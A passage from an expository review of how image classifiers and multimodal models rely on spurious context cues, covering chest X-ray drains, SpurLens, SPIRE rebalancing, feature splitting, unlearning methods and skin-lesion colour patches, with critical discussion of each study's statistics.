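The good result for benches may not carry over to a tie classifier that relies on both people and cats. Such a classifier would look more like the easier case, because its highest scores would require a person to be present and a cat to be absent. But generated pictures of benches often lack wood or a beach, which exposes an incomplete explanation, while generated pictures of people in ties will almost never include a cat unless someone asks for one. The program could therefore conclude that the classifier relies on people, get results consistent with this from every new picture, and stop without testing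 a picture with a cat.

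## Failures when a usual cue is missing: chest X-rays and multimodal models

An image classifier can miss a tie when no person is present. Researchers have documented similar failures, in which a usual cue is absent, in medicine and in multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words. One of the most serious cases is failing to detect a collapsed lung when a medical device is absent from the X-ray.

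### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

In pneumothorax, a lung collapses because air gets between it and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A drain is therefore good evidence of a collapsed lung, but only because a doctor has already diagnosed the collapse.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing classifier for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.

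The team compared the groups by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it should have been about 0.91, the weighted average of the other two, if all three figures used the same X-rays without collapsed lungs. Those comparison X-rays may therefore have differed, which makes the size of the gap uncertain.

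A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so a hospital that wanted software to flag urgent X-rays would care mainly about patients without drains. The classifier did much worse on these patients than it did overall, and it did best on patients with drains, whose doctors already knew the diagnosis.

The study compared unedited X-rays, so the missing drain may not explain the whole difference. Doctors may leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and a small collapse is harder to see. Editing X-rays to remove or add a drain would help separate these explanations.

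Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also grouped the X-rays of collapsed lungs automatically by the activity in the network's last layer. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. Photographs of frisbees without people or dogs were too scattered for this kind of grouping. But chest X-rays all show the same part of the body from the same direction, so a missing drain may stand out more than a missing person does in everyday photographs.

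### A classifier that did equally well without drains

A year later, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) tested three earlier models on 1,962 X-rays. Without drains, the models' AUCs fell from 0.895 to 0.816, from 0.844 to 0.787 and from 0.940 to 0.890. A fall in AUC can understate the effect on patients. The third model's developers had reported that it found 13.2% fewer of the collapsed lungs without drains, compared with the 5.3% fall in AUC.

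The team's own classifier, which first cropped each X-ray to the lungs, had an AUC of 0.941 both with and without drains. The network had the same design as the one in the 2019 study, so the design alone doesn't make a classifier rely on drains. The two were trained on different images, but the paper doesn't test whether that explains the different results. A second network, which learned from outlines of the collapsed area, also did as well without drains (0.927) as with them (0.919). A third used only four patches near the tops and bottoms of the lungs, and its AUC was 5.8% lower without drains than overall.

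Only 39 of the test X-rays showed a collapsed lung without a drain. With so few cases, an AUC of 0.941 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the classifier could still do noticeably worse on X-rays without drains.

Graf and colleagues then used their system to search 20,000 X-ray studies for signs of collapsed lungs that radiologists hadn't mentioned in their reports. It skipped patients with a drain because their doctors already knew about the collapse. It flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed nine of them.

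### How SpurLens looks for missing cues

Multimodal models learn from far more varied images than a chest X-ray classifier does, but unusual surroundings still affect them. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, found that one such model, Llama-3.2, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. Their method, also called SpurLens, finds such cues without human help:

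1. The language model GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that commonly appear with the target. Further questions remove unsuitable ones, such as parts of the target.
2. A detector that can search for any named object scores each image by how confidently it finds each cue.
3. For each cue, the researchers take the 100 COCO images with the highest scores and the 100 with the lowest. They ask the multimodal model whether it sees the target, using three wordings of the question.
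4. They subtract the share of "yes" answers in the low-scoring images from the share in the high-scoring ones, and keep the cue with the largest difference.

If every image contains the target, this difference is the recall gap. To measure the hallucination gap, which is the difference in false sightings, the researchers repeat the steps on images that lack the target but come from the same broad COCO group, such as animals or vehicles. The table shows the COCO results, averaged over the object categories.

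| Model | Target recognised, with cue | Target recognised, without cue | False sightings, with cue | False sightings, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |

The cue made false detections eight times as common for GPT-4o-mini and roughly 20 times as common for Qwen3.5. For LLaVA, a bird feeder was the strongest trigger for detecting a bird, much as feeders led ImageNet classifiers to predict "hummingbird".

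Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is the newest model in the table. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They also tested a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series on ImageNet classes with strong cues. Its recognition rate for gymnastic horizontal bars was 22.7 percentage points lower in images without a foam pit.

### How choosing the largest gap inflates the average

Even if no cue had any effect, chance would make some gaps positive, and SpurLens would report the largest. For GPT-4o-mini, average recognition across the two groups was about 78%, so with 100 images in each group, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.9 points. By chance alone, the largest of 16 such differences would average about 1.77 standard errors, or 10.4 points.

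Hosseini and colleagues measured the same effect by ranking the images at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. That gap averaged 10.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 20.4 for the real cues. For the three older open models, it averaged 8.4 to 8.7 points, compared with 14.8 to 16.0. The cues therefore have a real effect, but the published averages overstate it. Subtracting the random figure wouldn't give the true size either, because a strong cue depends less on chance to produce the largest gap.

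The paper gives no random baseline for Qwen3.5. The same calculation gives about 7 points, so much of that model's 10.5-point gap could come from how the cue was selected. Choosing the cue on half the images and measuring its gap on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

The images with and without a cue can also differ in other ways. For three of the five models, the strongest cue for ties was a lapel pin, with gaps of 18 to 33 points. A detector can usually find a lapel pin only in a close-up, where the tie is large too. Close-ups may also explain why GPT-4o-mini recognised keyboards 67 points more often when a wrist rest was present.

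Some detections counted as false may be correct. Tea was the strongest trigger for reporting a cup in four of the five models, and tea is usually served in something like a cup. The team excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from this test because COCO's labels often omit them, but the labels omit other objects too.

Hosseini and colleagues ran one check that did not require choosing a cue. They compared random images from the target's broad COCO group with random images from other groups. None of the images contained the target, but GPT-4o-mini reported it in 2.6% of the related images and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. Some of that difference may be due to resemblance, since objects in the same group can look alike, as cars and trucks do.

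The team also removed the pieces of each image that contained the target before the model processed them. The three older open models still reported the target in 35% to 40% of COCO images with a strong cue and in 15% to 16% of those without one. For black images, the rate was at most 5.5%. The models could therefore answer "yes" from the surroundings alone, although a shadow or a gripping hand may have revealed the missing object.

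### Warning the model about misleading cues

A multimodal model accepts instructions, so a user could tell it not to rely on the surroundings. Hosseini and colleagues tested five changes to the question on the three older open models. The table shows their average results for ImageNet classes.

| Question | Target recognised without cue | Recall gap | False sightings with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 87.3% | 7.6 points | 11.0% |
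| Majority vote over three wordings | 88.6% | 7.3 points | 9.0% |
| General warning about misleading backgrounds | 89.2% | 8.3 points | 18.7% |
| Describe the image first | 79.6% | 13.7 points | 5.7% |
| Warning with a list of possible cues | 76.8% | 11.4 points | 7.1% |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 85.7% | 8.2 points | 8.2% |

Only the majority vote narrowed the average recall gap, and by just 0.3 points. Most of the other changes seem to have altered how likely the models were to answer yes. When a model described the image first, false detections fell by about half, but it missed more targets that lacked their usual cue. The general warning increased false detections and reduced those misses.

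Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, had more success with a warning. They collected 124 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. Random guessing would score about 41% on these questions. Asking the model to name possible misleading features before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16% to 42%. Part of that gain probably comes from selection, because almost any change would help on questions chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong. But accuracy also rose from 35% to 50% for Llama-3.2 and from 38% to 52% for Qwen2.5.

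The two results may differ because a model can discount an umbrella in the image, whereas an image of a hydrant in a warehouse contains no misleading object to discount. In SpurLens, naming the strongest cue reduced false sightings but not the recall gap, which fits this explanation. The general warning nearly doubled false sightings, which doesn't fit. However, it also included an instruction not to ignore real objects, which may have made the models more likely to say yes.

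The umbrella counts against the right answer, "sunny", only because it supports "rainy". Firemen lowered the score for "peafowl" through the same competition between labels. Yang and colleagues kept only questions in which a cue favoured a wrong answer, so their collection can't show how often a cue lowers a label's score without supporting another label.

### Does the problem start in the vision encoder?

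In a multimodal model, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model uses to answer questions. To study the encoder alone, Hosseini and colleagues averaged the numbers that Qwen2-VL's encoder produced for each image. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages for each of 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues. With the largest training sets, these classifiers had an average recall gap of 8.2 points, compared with about 6 points for the full model. The researchers conclude that the bias is present in the encoder itself and that rewording a question can't fully correct it.

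The evidence for this is limited. The linear classifiers learned from photographs in which the targets usually appeared with their cues, so they could have learned there to rely on the cues, as the linear classifier in Nagarajan and colleagues' digit experiment did. Classes with large gaps in the linear classifiers also didn't reliably have large gaps in the full model. The correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance with only 15 classes.

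### Hard positives and hard negatives

Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, used COCO's outlines to find difficult photographs automatically. They treat an object as a context cue for a target if, in photographs of the target, it covers on average at least 5% more of the image than the target does. A hard positive contains the target, but every context cue covers less than 10% of the image. A hard negative lacks the target, but at least one cue covers more than 10%.

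An ordinary classifier missed 46.0% of hard-positive fire hydrants and 83.1% of hard-positive ties, or about 113 of the 136 ties. It raised false alarms on only 1.4% of the hard negatives for ties, or about 89 of 6,347. The paper doesn't give a separate miss rate for easy positives, so the difference in recall between easy and hard positives is unknown.

Many of the hard-positive photographs of ties probably did include a person. The test set had 778 photographs with ties, and if 5% of them lacked a person, as in COCO generally, only about 39 would have no person. If people are a context cue for ties, most of the 136 hard positives would show a person who covers less than a tenth of the image. The tie of someone that far away looks very small, which may be why the classifier missed it.

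False alarms need checking too. Among the hard negatives for ties, the classifier did worst on an image that did contain a tie, which COCO's annotators had not labelled.

The definition also assumes that context always helps. Madras and Zemel state that the presence of any cue supports the target and the absence of all cues counts against it. Cats appear in about 1.4% of tie photographs, so even if each cat filled the whole picture, cats would cover an average of only 1.4% of the image, which is too little to qualify as a cue for ties. A photograph of a cat wearing a tie counts as a hard positive because no person is present, whether or not the cat lowers the score.

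Their second definition compares a photograph's captions with typical captions for the target. By this measure, a photograph of a giraffe with a few cows behind it is a hard positive for cows, even though the cows stand on grass. The measure could pick up objects that count as evidence against the target, but it doesn't distinguish their presence from the absence of objects that usually appear with the target.

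### Scenes that make an object unlikely

The ContextShift tests of object detectors rate whole scenes rather than single cues. Zlotnikov and colleagues measure how well an object o suits a type of scene s with

compatibility = log(P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s))) / −log P(o, s)

where P(o, s) is the share of images that show both. The value is positive if the object is more common in that type of scene than chance would predict, and negative if it is less common. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

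As described earlier, detectors missed many more objects after the researchers pasted the objects onto new natural backgrounds. The detectors often failed to propose any box for the object, even one with a very low score. In the least compatible fifth of scenes, the share of objects with any well-placed box fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the score threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects.

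Unlike the other tests, this one deliberately includes scenes that make an object unlikely. But a low rating doesn't show why a detector fails. The detector may miss a pizza in a Zen garden because the raked gravel lowers its score for pizza or because there is no table.

Plain backgrounds could help separate these causes because they remove both helpful and harmful scenery. Misses rose by an average of 13.3% on solid colours, compared with 90% to 227% on natural backgrounds. The gap may mean that unsuitable scenery does active harm, or only that natural scenery is more distracting. The tests on plain backgrounds also kept every labelled object in the photograph, including the target's usual companions, while the tests on natural backgrounds used photographs with a single object. Placing the same lone objects on plain, neutral and unsuitable backgrounds would give a fairer comparison.

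### What it would take to find negative cues

The radiologist who reviewed the missed collapsed lungs could have noticed an object present in many of the X-rays as easily as one missing from many. SpurLens is much less likely to find a negative cue. GPT-4 proposes only things that commonly appear with the target, which would rarely include a cat when the target is a tie. SpurLens then keeps the cue with the largest gap, so it discards any cue that made recognition worse unless every cue did. That happened for stick insects with Llama-3.2, where the largest gap was −1.3 points, but with 50 images in each group, a gap that small is probably noise.

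These studies found many positive cues but didn't measure how often negative patterns occur, so they don't show that negative patterns are rare.

SpurLens already calculates a signed gap for every proposed cue, so it could report the lowest gap as well as the highest without querying the model again. Chance would exaggerate the negative gaps as it does the positive ones, so they would need the same comparison with random rankings. GPT-4 would also have to propose objects that seldom appear with the target, so SpurLens would face the same shortage of photographs that limited SPIRE. If a collection has only about 33 photographs of ties with cats, about 67 of the 100 images ranked highest for "cat" will have no cat, and the measured gap will be only about a third of the true one.

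## Reducing reliance by rebalancing the training images

Cats and ties seldom appear together in COCO photographs, so a classifier that lowers its tie score when a cat is present makes slightly smaller errors in training. Changing the mix of training images can remove that advantage. Plumb and colleagues' method, SPIRE, first finds patterns by covering objects, then adds edited copies to the training photographs and retrains the classifier on the result.

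### The balanced distribution

SPIRE moves the training images towards a mix called the balanced distribution. In this mix, the target is as common as before, but the cue appears in half of the images with the target and half of those without it, so the cue is no evidence for or against the target. For rackets and people, 1.5% of images would show a racket with a person, 1.5% a racket alone, 48.5% a person alone and 48.5% neither.

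Target and cue would also be independent if the cue kept its natural frequency in both halves. Plumb and colleagues reject this option because it can change which images matter most. Dining tables appear in 76% of photographs with forks but in only 10% of all photographs. At the natural frequency, the ratio of forks with tables to forks without them would fall from about 3:1 to 1:9. A frequency of 50% gives the two groups equal weight. It also avoids reversing the original correlation, since a reversal would penalise the classifier for using the cue at all.

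The researchers test classifiers on the same mix but use only unedited photographs, because otherwise a classifier could score well by recognising traces of editing.

### An example with 200 images

Plumb and colleagues illustrate the method with 200 images. The target appears in half of them, and so does the cue. Let p be the share of cue images that also contain the target. The correlation between target and cue is strongly positive at p = 0.9 and equally strong but negative at p = 0.1. The table also shows the removal-only method of Shetty and colleagues, described below.

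| Image group | p = 0.9: original | SPIRE | Removal only | p = 0.1: original | SPIRE | Removal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target with cue | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Target without cue | 10 | 90 | 55 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Cue without target | 10 | 90 | 55 | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 | 10 | 90 | 190 |

At p = 0.9, SPIRE enlarges the two small groups by editing copies of images from the two large ones. It covers the cue in 40 copies of images with both objects and covers the target in another 40. It adds the target to 40 copies of images with neither object and adds the cue to another 40. Each small group grows from 10 images to 90.

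At p = 0.1, the large groups contain images with only one of the objects. SPIRE adds the missing object in 80 copies, which then show both, and covers the object in another 80, which then show neither. All four groups again reach 90. In general, the share of images copied for each edit is (2p − 1)/(2p) when p is above 0.5 and (0.5 − p)/(1 − p) when it is below. Both formulas give four ninths in these examples, or 40 out of 90.

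The group sizes are the same for both signs, but the edits differ. At p = 0.9, half of the copies with a covered object contain the target, and so do half of the copies with an added object, so the traces of editing don't predict the label. At p = 0.1, every copy with an added object contains the target and no copy with a covered object does. A classifier could get all 160 copies right by answering yes to a pasted outline and no to a grey box, without changing how it treats cats. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

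The groups that are too small determine which edits are needed, so an edit can reveal whether the target is present. Turning an image with one object into an image with both requires adding an object, and the result always contains the target. Decoy edits could hide this signal. For example, a researcher could cover a patch of background in 80 images that contain the target and paste an unrelated object into 80 images that don't. The group sizes would stay at 90, and each kind of edit would appear equally often with and without the target.

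### Why removing objects isn't enough

Shetty and colleagues had earlier trained classifiers on extra copies of photographs, each with one randomly chosen object removed by inpainting. In the 200-image example, this adds one edited copy of each image that contains an object. At p = 0.1, the 10 images with both objects produce 5 copies with only the target and 5 with only the cue. The 180 images with a single object produce 180 copies with neither. The number of images with both stays at 10, because removing an object can't create an image that contains both.

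Removal weakens the correlation. Before removal, 10% of images with the cue and 90% of images without it contain the target. Afterwards, the shares are about 10% and 33%. But the change comes entirely from adding images with neither object, so the classifier still trains on only 10 examples of the combination it gets wrong. Being edited also predicts the target's absence more strongly than with a positive correlation. At p = 0.1, 185 of the 190 edited copies lack the target, compared with 65 of 110 at p = 0.9.

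On COCO, the method raised average precision from 0.62 to 0.65 (out of 1) for photographs containing a single object, and from 0.60 to 0.61 overall. Single-object photographs test whether a classifier can recognize an object without the others that usually appear with it, so they don't measure reliance on negative cues. On UnRel, a collection of unusual scenes such as a dog riding a bike, average precision rose from 0.50 to 0.54.

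A second version penalised the classifier for failing the strict form of the test described earlier, and reduced the failure rate from 34% to 25%. The penalty can't correct a negative pattern, because that test can't detect a negative cue.

### The controlled experiment

Plumb and colleagues compared methods on patterns of known strength, using the training sets of 2,000 photographs described earlier. They built these sets for the 13 pairs of COCO objects that had at least 100 test images in each of the four groups. In each set, half of the photographs contained the target and half contained the cue, and p ranged from 0.025 to 0.975. They kept the 8 pairs for which the classifier relied on the correlation and averaged the results over eight training runs per pair.

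This design compares positive and negative patterns more fairly than COCO does, because the images that contradict the pattern are equally scarce in both cases. At p = 0.975, a training set has 25 images of the target without the cue, and at p = 0.025 it has 25 images of the target with the cue.

SPIRE produced the most accurate classifiers on the balanced distribution when p was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. No method made much difference at 0.4 or 0.6, probably because such weak correlations create only weak patterns. The researchers also tested five earlier methods. Two penalise attributions that fall on the wrong part of the image, one combines copies that lack the target with a constraint on how the score changes between original and copy, and the other two are Shetty and colleagues' removal-only training and Singh and colleagues' feature splitting. Most of the five helped when p was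 0.9 or more, but only feature splitting helped below 0.5, and only mildly.

The accuracies for separate groups of images support the claim that SPIRE weakened the negative patterns. When p was below 0.5, accuracy rose on images with both objects and fell on images of the target alone, where the absence of the other object had previously helped the classifier.

The removal-only and gradient-based methods reduced the recall and hallucination gaps considerably, but lost accuracy on the balanced distribution when p was below 0.9. A gap can shrink simply because a classifier gets worse on the images it used to handle well, so Plumb and colleagues look at the gaps and the balanced accuracy together.

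SPIRE also differed from the two other methods in removing objects with grey boxes rather than inpainting. The researchers reran the comparison with grey boxes for all three methods and without the constraint. SPIRE still had the best balanced accuracy and the smallest recall gap, which suggests that the mix of images matters more than the type of edit.

However, the team tuned the methods on one pair, bottle and person, at p = 0.95, which favoured positive patterns. An earlier method that failed below 0.5 might do better with settings chosen for a negative pattern, although SPIRE worked below 0.5 without them. The pairs also had to appear together fairly often, so cats and ties would not have qualified. The experiment shows that SPIRE can weaken negative patterns between common objects, but not how well it works for rare combinations.

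### How feature splitting works

Singh and colleagues designed feature splitting for objects that a classifier misses without their usual companions. Just before the final step, the network describes each photograph with 2,048 numbers. The method divides them into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and the score for a label is

score = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that training adjusts. For most photographs, training proceeds as usual. When a photograph shows the target without its companion, such as skis without a person, training replaces x₂ with its recent average and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network can then reduce its error only through the first half, which has to learn what skis look like on their own. At test time the classifier uses both halves, so it can still benefit from a person who is present.

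The rare photographs also get extra weight in the penalty, equal to the square root of the number of photographs with the companion divided by the number without it. For skis this is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7. The count of 2,180 comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that the published figure of 2,209 was a mistake. Singh and colleagues confirmed the error.

Across the 20 most affected categories, average precision without the companion rose from 24.5 to 28.8, while average precision with it barely changed, from 66.2 to 66.0. For skis without people, the gain was 24.2 points. Multiplying the penalty on the rare photographs by 10 instead raised average precision without the companion to 30.4 but reduced average precision with it to 60.8.

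Kim and colleagues obtained a similar gain, from 23.9 to 28.1. When they tested the two parts of the method separately, splitting gave 23.6 and the extra weight gave 24.0, so neither part helped much by itself.

For a negative cue, the rare photographs show the target with the cue, so the first half would have to learn from photographs of ties with cats. COCO has about 33 of these, slightly more than the 29 photographs of skis without people, and the formula would give them almost the same weight, about 8.6. If 29 photographs are enough to improve recognition of skis by 24 points, having so few examples may not rule out the same approach for ties with cats. Someone would have to specify the pair first, because Singh and colleagues' selection procedure can't return it.

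### Results on the full COCO collection

The balanced distribution is impractical for rare objects. Placing a cat in half of the COCO photographs that have no tie would require far more edited copies than there are real photographs of cats. For the full collection, Plumb and colleagues therefore ask only that the target be equally common with and without the cue, and that half of the edited copies contain the target.

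For a positive pair such as racket and person, rebalancing starts with photographs that contain both objects. The person is covered in some copies and the racket in an equal number. By the counts given earlier, the pair would need about 250 copies of each kind for every 10,000 photographs.

For a negative pair, they paste the cue into equal numbers of photographs with the target alone and with neither object. The required number n for ties and cats follows from the estimated group sizes:

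(33 + n) / (3,283 + 2n) = 2,429 / 78,798

The left side is the share of cat photographs that contain a tie after editing, and the right side is the share among photographs without a cat. The solution is about 73, so pasting cats into 73 photographs of ties and 73 with neither object would remove the correlation. To avoid adding too many edited images, Plumb and colleagues then multiplied the number for each pair by a factor between 0.1 and 1, using the factor that worked best in tuning.

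This approach avoids the problem in the 200-image example, where every added object meant that the target was present, but it couldn't be used there. Pasting the cue equally into images with and without the target never raises the target's share of images with the cue above half, and the example requires 90%. In COCO, half of the images with a pasted cat contain a tie, compared with only 3% of photographs, so a visible cut-out edge becomes evidence for a tie. Plumb and colleagues are unsure whether half or the natural rate is the better choice. Pasting cats in at the natural rate would dilute the correlation but never remove it, because the real photographs would still contain too few ties with cats.

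The team corrected all 29 patterns together, retraining only the final-layer weights for the affected labels. The table shows averages over eight runs. Average precision is out of 100, and the gaps are mean changes from the original classifier.

| Measure | Original classifier | SPIRE | Feature splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, balanced distribution | 46.2 | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| Average recall gap | – | −14.2% | +9.7% |
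| Average hallucination gap | – | −28.1% | +25.7% |
| Average precision, original COCO mix | 64.1 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| Average precision, UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Average precision, SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 | 18.6 |

SPIRE's gains are modest but fairly consistent. Balanced average precision rose for 21 of the 29 patterns, and the gaps generally shrank for 24. The small loss on the original mix of images is expected because the patterns help there. Feature splitting did worse than in the controlled experiment, perhaps because it has to divide the same numbers into "usual" and "unusual" halves for many patterns at once. A few bad cases increased its mean gaps, but the median changes were small reductions.

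Plumb and colleagues chart each of the 29 patterns but average the positive and negative ones together, and only one of the nine pairs they list by name is clearly negative. If there were only a few negative patterns, SPIRE could have failed on all of them without changing the averages much. UnRel and SpatialSense offer indirect evidence, because both contain objects in unusual surroundings. A classifier that treats a bike as evidence against a dog should do badly on an image of a dog riding a bike. But many of these scenes also lack the things that usually appear with the object, so the improvement on UnRel could come entirely from weakening positive patterns.

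### When edits can't change the label

Plumb and colleagues rebalanced the training images for a classifier that distinguishes runways from streets. For every photograph with an airplane, they added a copy without airplanes, and for every photograph without one, they added a copy with an airplane. Covering an airplane doesn't change whether the scene is a runway or a street. Average precision on the balanced distribution rose from 48.9 to 83.2, by far their largest gain.

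This procedure is the same for positive and negative cues, because it gives each label equal numbers of images with and without the cue. For example, an airplane is a positive cue for "runway" and a negative one for "street", and the same copies correct both. However, grey boxes appear mostly in runway photographs, as airplanes did, so the classifier could start to rely on the boxes.

Another variant needs no edited pictures. It trains a linear classifier to detect people from the network's internal representation of a photograph, then shifts that representation until the classifier's prediction changes. This adds or removes a person in the representation without changing the photograph. For rackets, it raised balanced average precision from 79.9 to 81.0 and reduced the hallucination gap by 44.9%, but the recall gap by only 9.1%. It was tested only on this positive pair. For ties and cats,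 it would avoid both cut-out edges and having to choose where to put the cat, as long as the shift resembled the effect of a real cat.

### Generating and pasting rare combinations

Image generators can now produce images that a training set lacks. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, generated images of objects without the things that usually appear with them. Inpainting a skier out of a photograph tends to leave the skis floating, so they instead fine-tuned a generator on each photograph until a new word represented its background. They then prompted it for skis in that background without a person, or with something else in the person's place, and used a second model to discard failed images.

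With 96,000 of these pictures, average precision rose from 24.1 to 29.5 without the companion and from 64.8 to 66.4 with it. With equal numbers of pictures, the method reached 27.2 and ordinary inpainting reached 25.3. These gains don't necessarily mean the classifier relied less on the companion, because Singh and colleagues' ratio of scores with and without the companion improved for only 3 of 14 classes, compared with 8 of 14 for feature splitting. The generator also introduced new correlations, such as between dining tables and wine glasses.

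Some of the pictures already show combinations that are rare in COCO, such as a dog beside a handbag. To correct a negative pattern, the researchers would have to request pictures of a tie and a cat together, and change the filter to keep only those with both.

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) chooses its own cues but excludes negative ones. It uses a model to list keywords for every image. For each class, it keeps only keywords whose presence makes the class more likely, then picks the one that gives the most information about the class. An editing model then changes either the cue or the target, for example turning a young woman into a young man or an old woman. When every young person in the training set was a woman and every old person a man, accuracy on the opposite combinations rose from 38.0% to 62.5%.

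With two classes, the rule does no harm, because a negative cue for "young" is a positive cue for "old". When Seo and colleagues tested the method without the rule, it returned "man" for both classes. In COCO, where "tie" has no opposite label, the rule would exclude cats. Dropping it wouldn't be enough, because the presence of people is far more informative about ties than the presence of cats, so people would still rank first.

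Pasting objects into random scenes doesn't require choosing a cue. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests object detectors on objects shown without their usual neighbours. For groups with five usual neighbours, detectors trained without pasting had a gap of 8 to 15 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for one trained with the paper's pasting method. The same detector scored highest on combinations of objects that never appear together in COCO. This result is the most relevant to rare pairs, but it doesn't show that the other detectors had learned to treat one object as evidence against another.

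Random mixing can also fail. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) doubled the training set by placing each object in a setting taken from another class. This worked well on simple tasks, such as telling land birds from water birds, but less well on harder ones.

COinCO, described in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), is a ready-made source of unusual combinations, with 97,722 COCO photographs in which a generator has replaced one object with another from the 80 categories. If the replacements were spread evenly, about 37 photographs of ties would have gained a cat, though the cat would have replaced the tie in some of them. COCO already has roughly that many photographs with both. The method in *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026) gives more control because it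 plans the position and size of every requested object before drawing it, but it was tested on road and drone images, not everyday scenes.

Janouskova and colleagues' program classifies both the whole photograph and a crop around each likely object, without changing the training images. It then uses the answer with the higher confidence, after adjusting for how object-like the crop is. Cropping can remove either a helpful person or a harmful cat, so it doesn't matter whether the pattern is positive or negative. But the program gives only one answer per photograph, and for a cat wearing a tie, that answer may well be "cat" rather than "tie".

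### Partition-aware unlearning

Unlearning means further training that makes a model less likely to give certain answers. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to multimodal models with a method called PURGE. Its most successful version, PURGE-M, sorts photographs into the four image groups, trains on two of them, and uses the other two only for testing. The training raises the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the target is there for photographs of the target without the cue, and lowers it for photographs of the cue without the target.

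For LLaVA-1.6, overall accuracy on the four groups rose from 54.4% to 77.5%, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 32.0% to 60.1%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.5% to 59.2%. In a separate test with the cue present and the target absent, the false positive rate fell from 56.0% to 19.8%.

PURGE-M excludes images with both objects and images with neither, the two groups in which a negative pattern causes errors. The table compares the images that several methods emphasise with the ones they would need to emphasise for a negative cue.

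| Method | Images emphasised for a positive cue | Images needed for a negative cue |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRE, equal class sizes | Target alone and cue alone | Both and neither |
| Removal only | Copies with one object fewer | Both, which removal can't create |
| Feature splitting | Target alone | Both |
| Generated pictures (Liang and colleagues) | Target alone | Both |
| PURGE-M | Target alone ("yes"), cue alone (less "yes") | Both ("yes"), neither (less "yes") |

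Applied unchanged to ties and cats, PURGE-M would strengthen the pattern it should remove, because it would train the model to output "yes" for ties without cats and not for cats without ties. Even with a positive cue, the training images contain the target only when the cue is absent, so the method could replace a positive pattern with a negative one. SPIRE avoids this by aiming to make the target and cue independent. The worst-group results suggest that PURGE-M didn't cause a severe reversal, since at least 59% of answers were correct in every group for both models. Comparing accuracy on targets with and without the cue would show whether it caused a milder one.

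Another version, PURGE-H, sorts photographs by whether the model answered correctly. It preserves correct answers and suppresses wrong ones, including misses, so it would need no change to handle a negative cue. It would still need enough photographs of ties with cats for the misses to appear.

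## Skin lesions: removing reliance on presence can leave reliance on absence

Rebalancing adds the combinations of objects that a training set lacks. A widely used collection of skin-lesion photographs contains no malignant lesion beside a coloured patch, so classifiers trained on it treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Researchers have tried to correct this by editing the images and by penalising the classifier during training when the patch affects its output.

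### Coloured patches in the ISIC images

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 2,506 images of malignant lesions and 19,298 of benign ones from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Coloured patches, which they describe as colour calibration charts, appear in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and in none of the malignant ones.

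If "malignant" is the target and the patch is the cue, the bias is −1, the lowest possible value. Because patches are common, unlike cats in COCO, their absence is also useful evidence. It multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.9, by the same calculation as for ties and cats.

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried to stop a classifier from using the patch, which they described as a sign of a benign lesion rather than as evidence against malignancy. They already knew about the patches, so their work doesn't contradict the claim that SPIRE was the first method to identify negative patterns. But researchers were already correcting such a pattern, under another name, before SPIRE.

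*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a similar case from hospital records, in which a model learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received better care.

### What happens when a patch is added or removed

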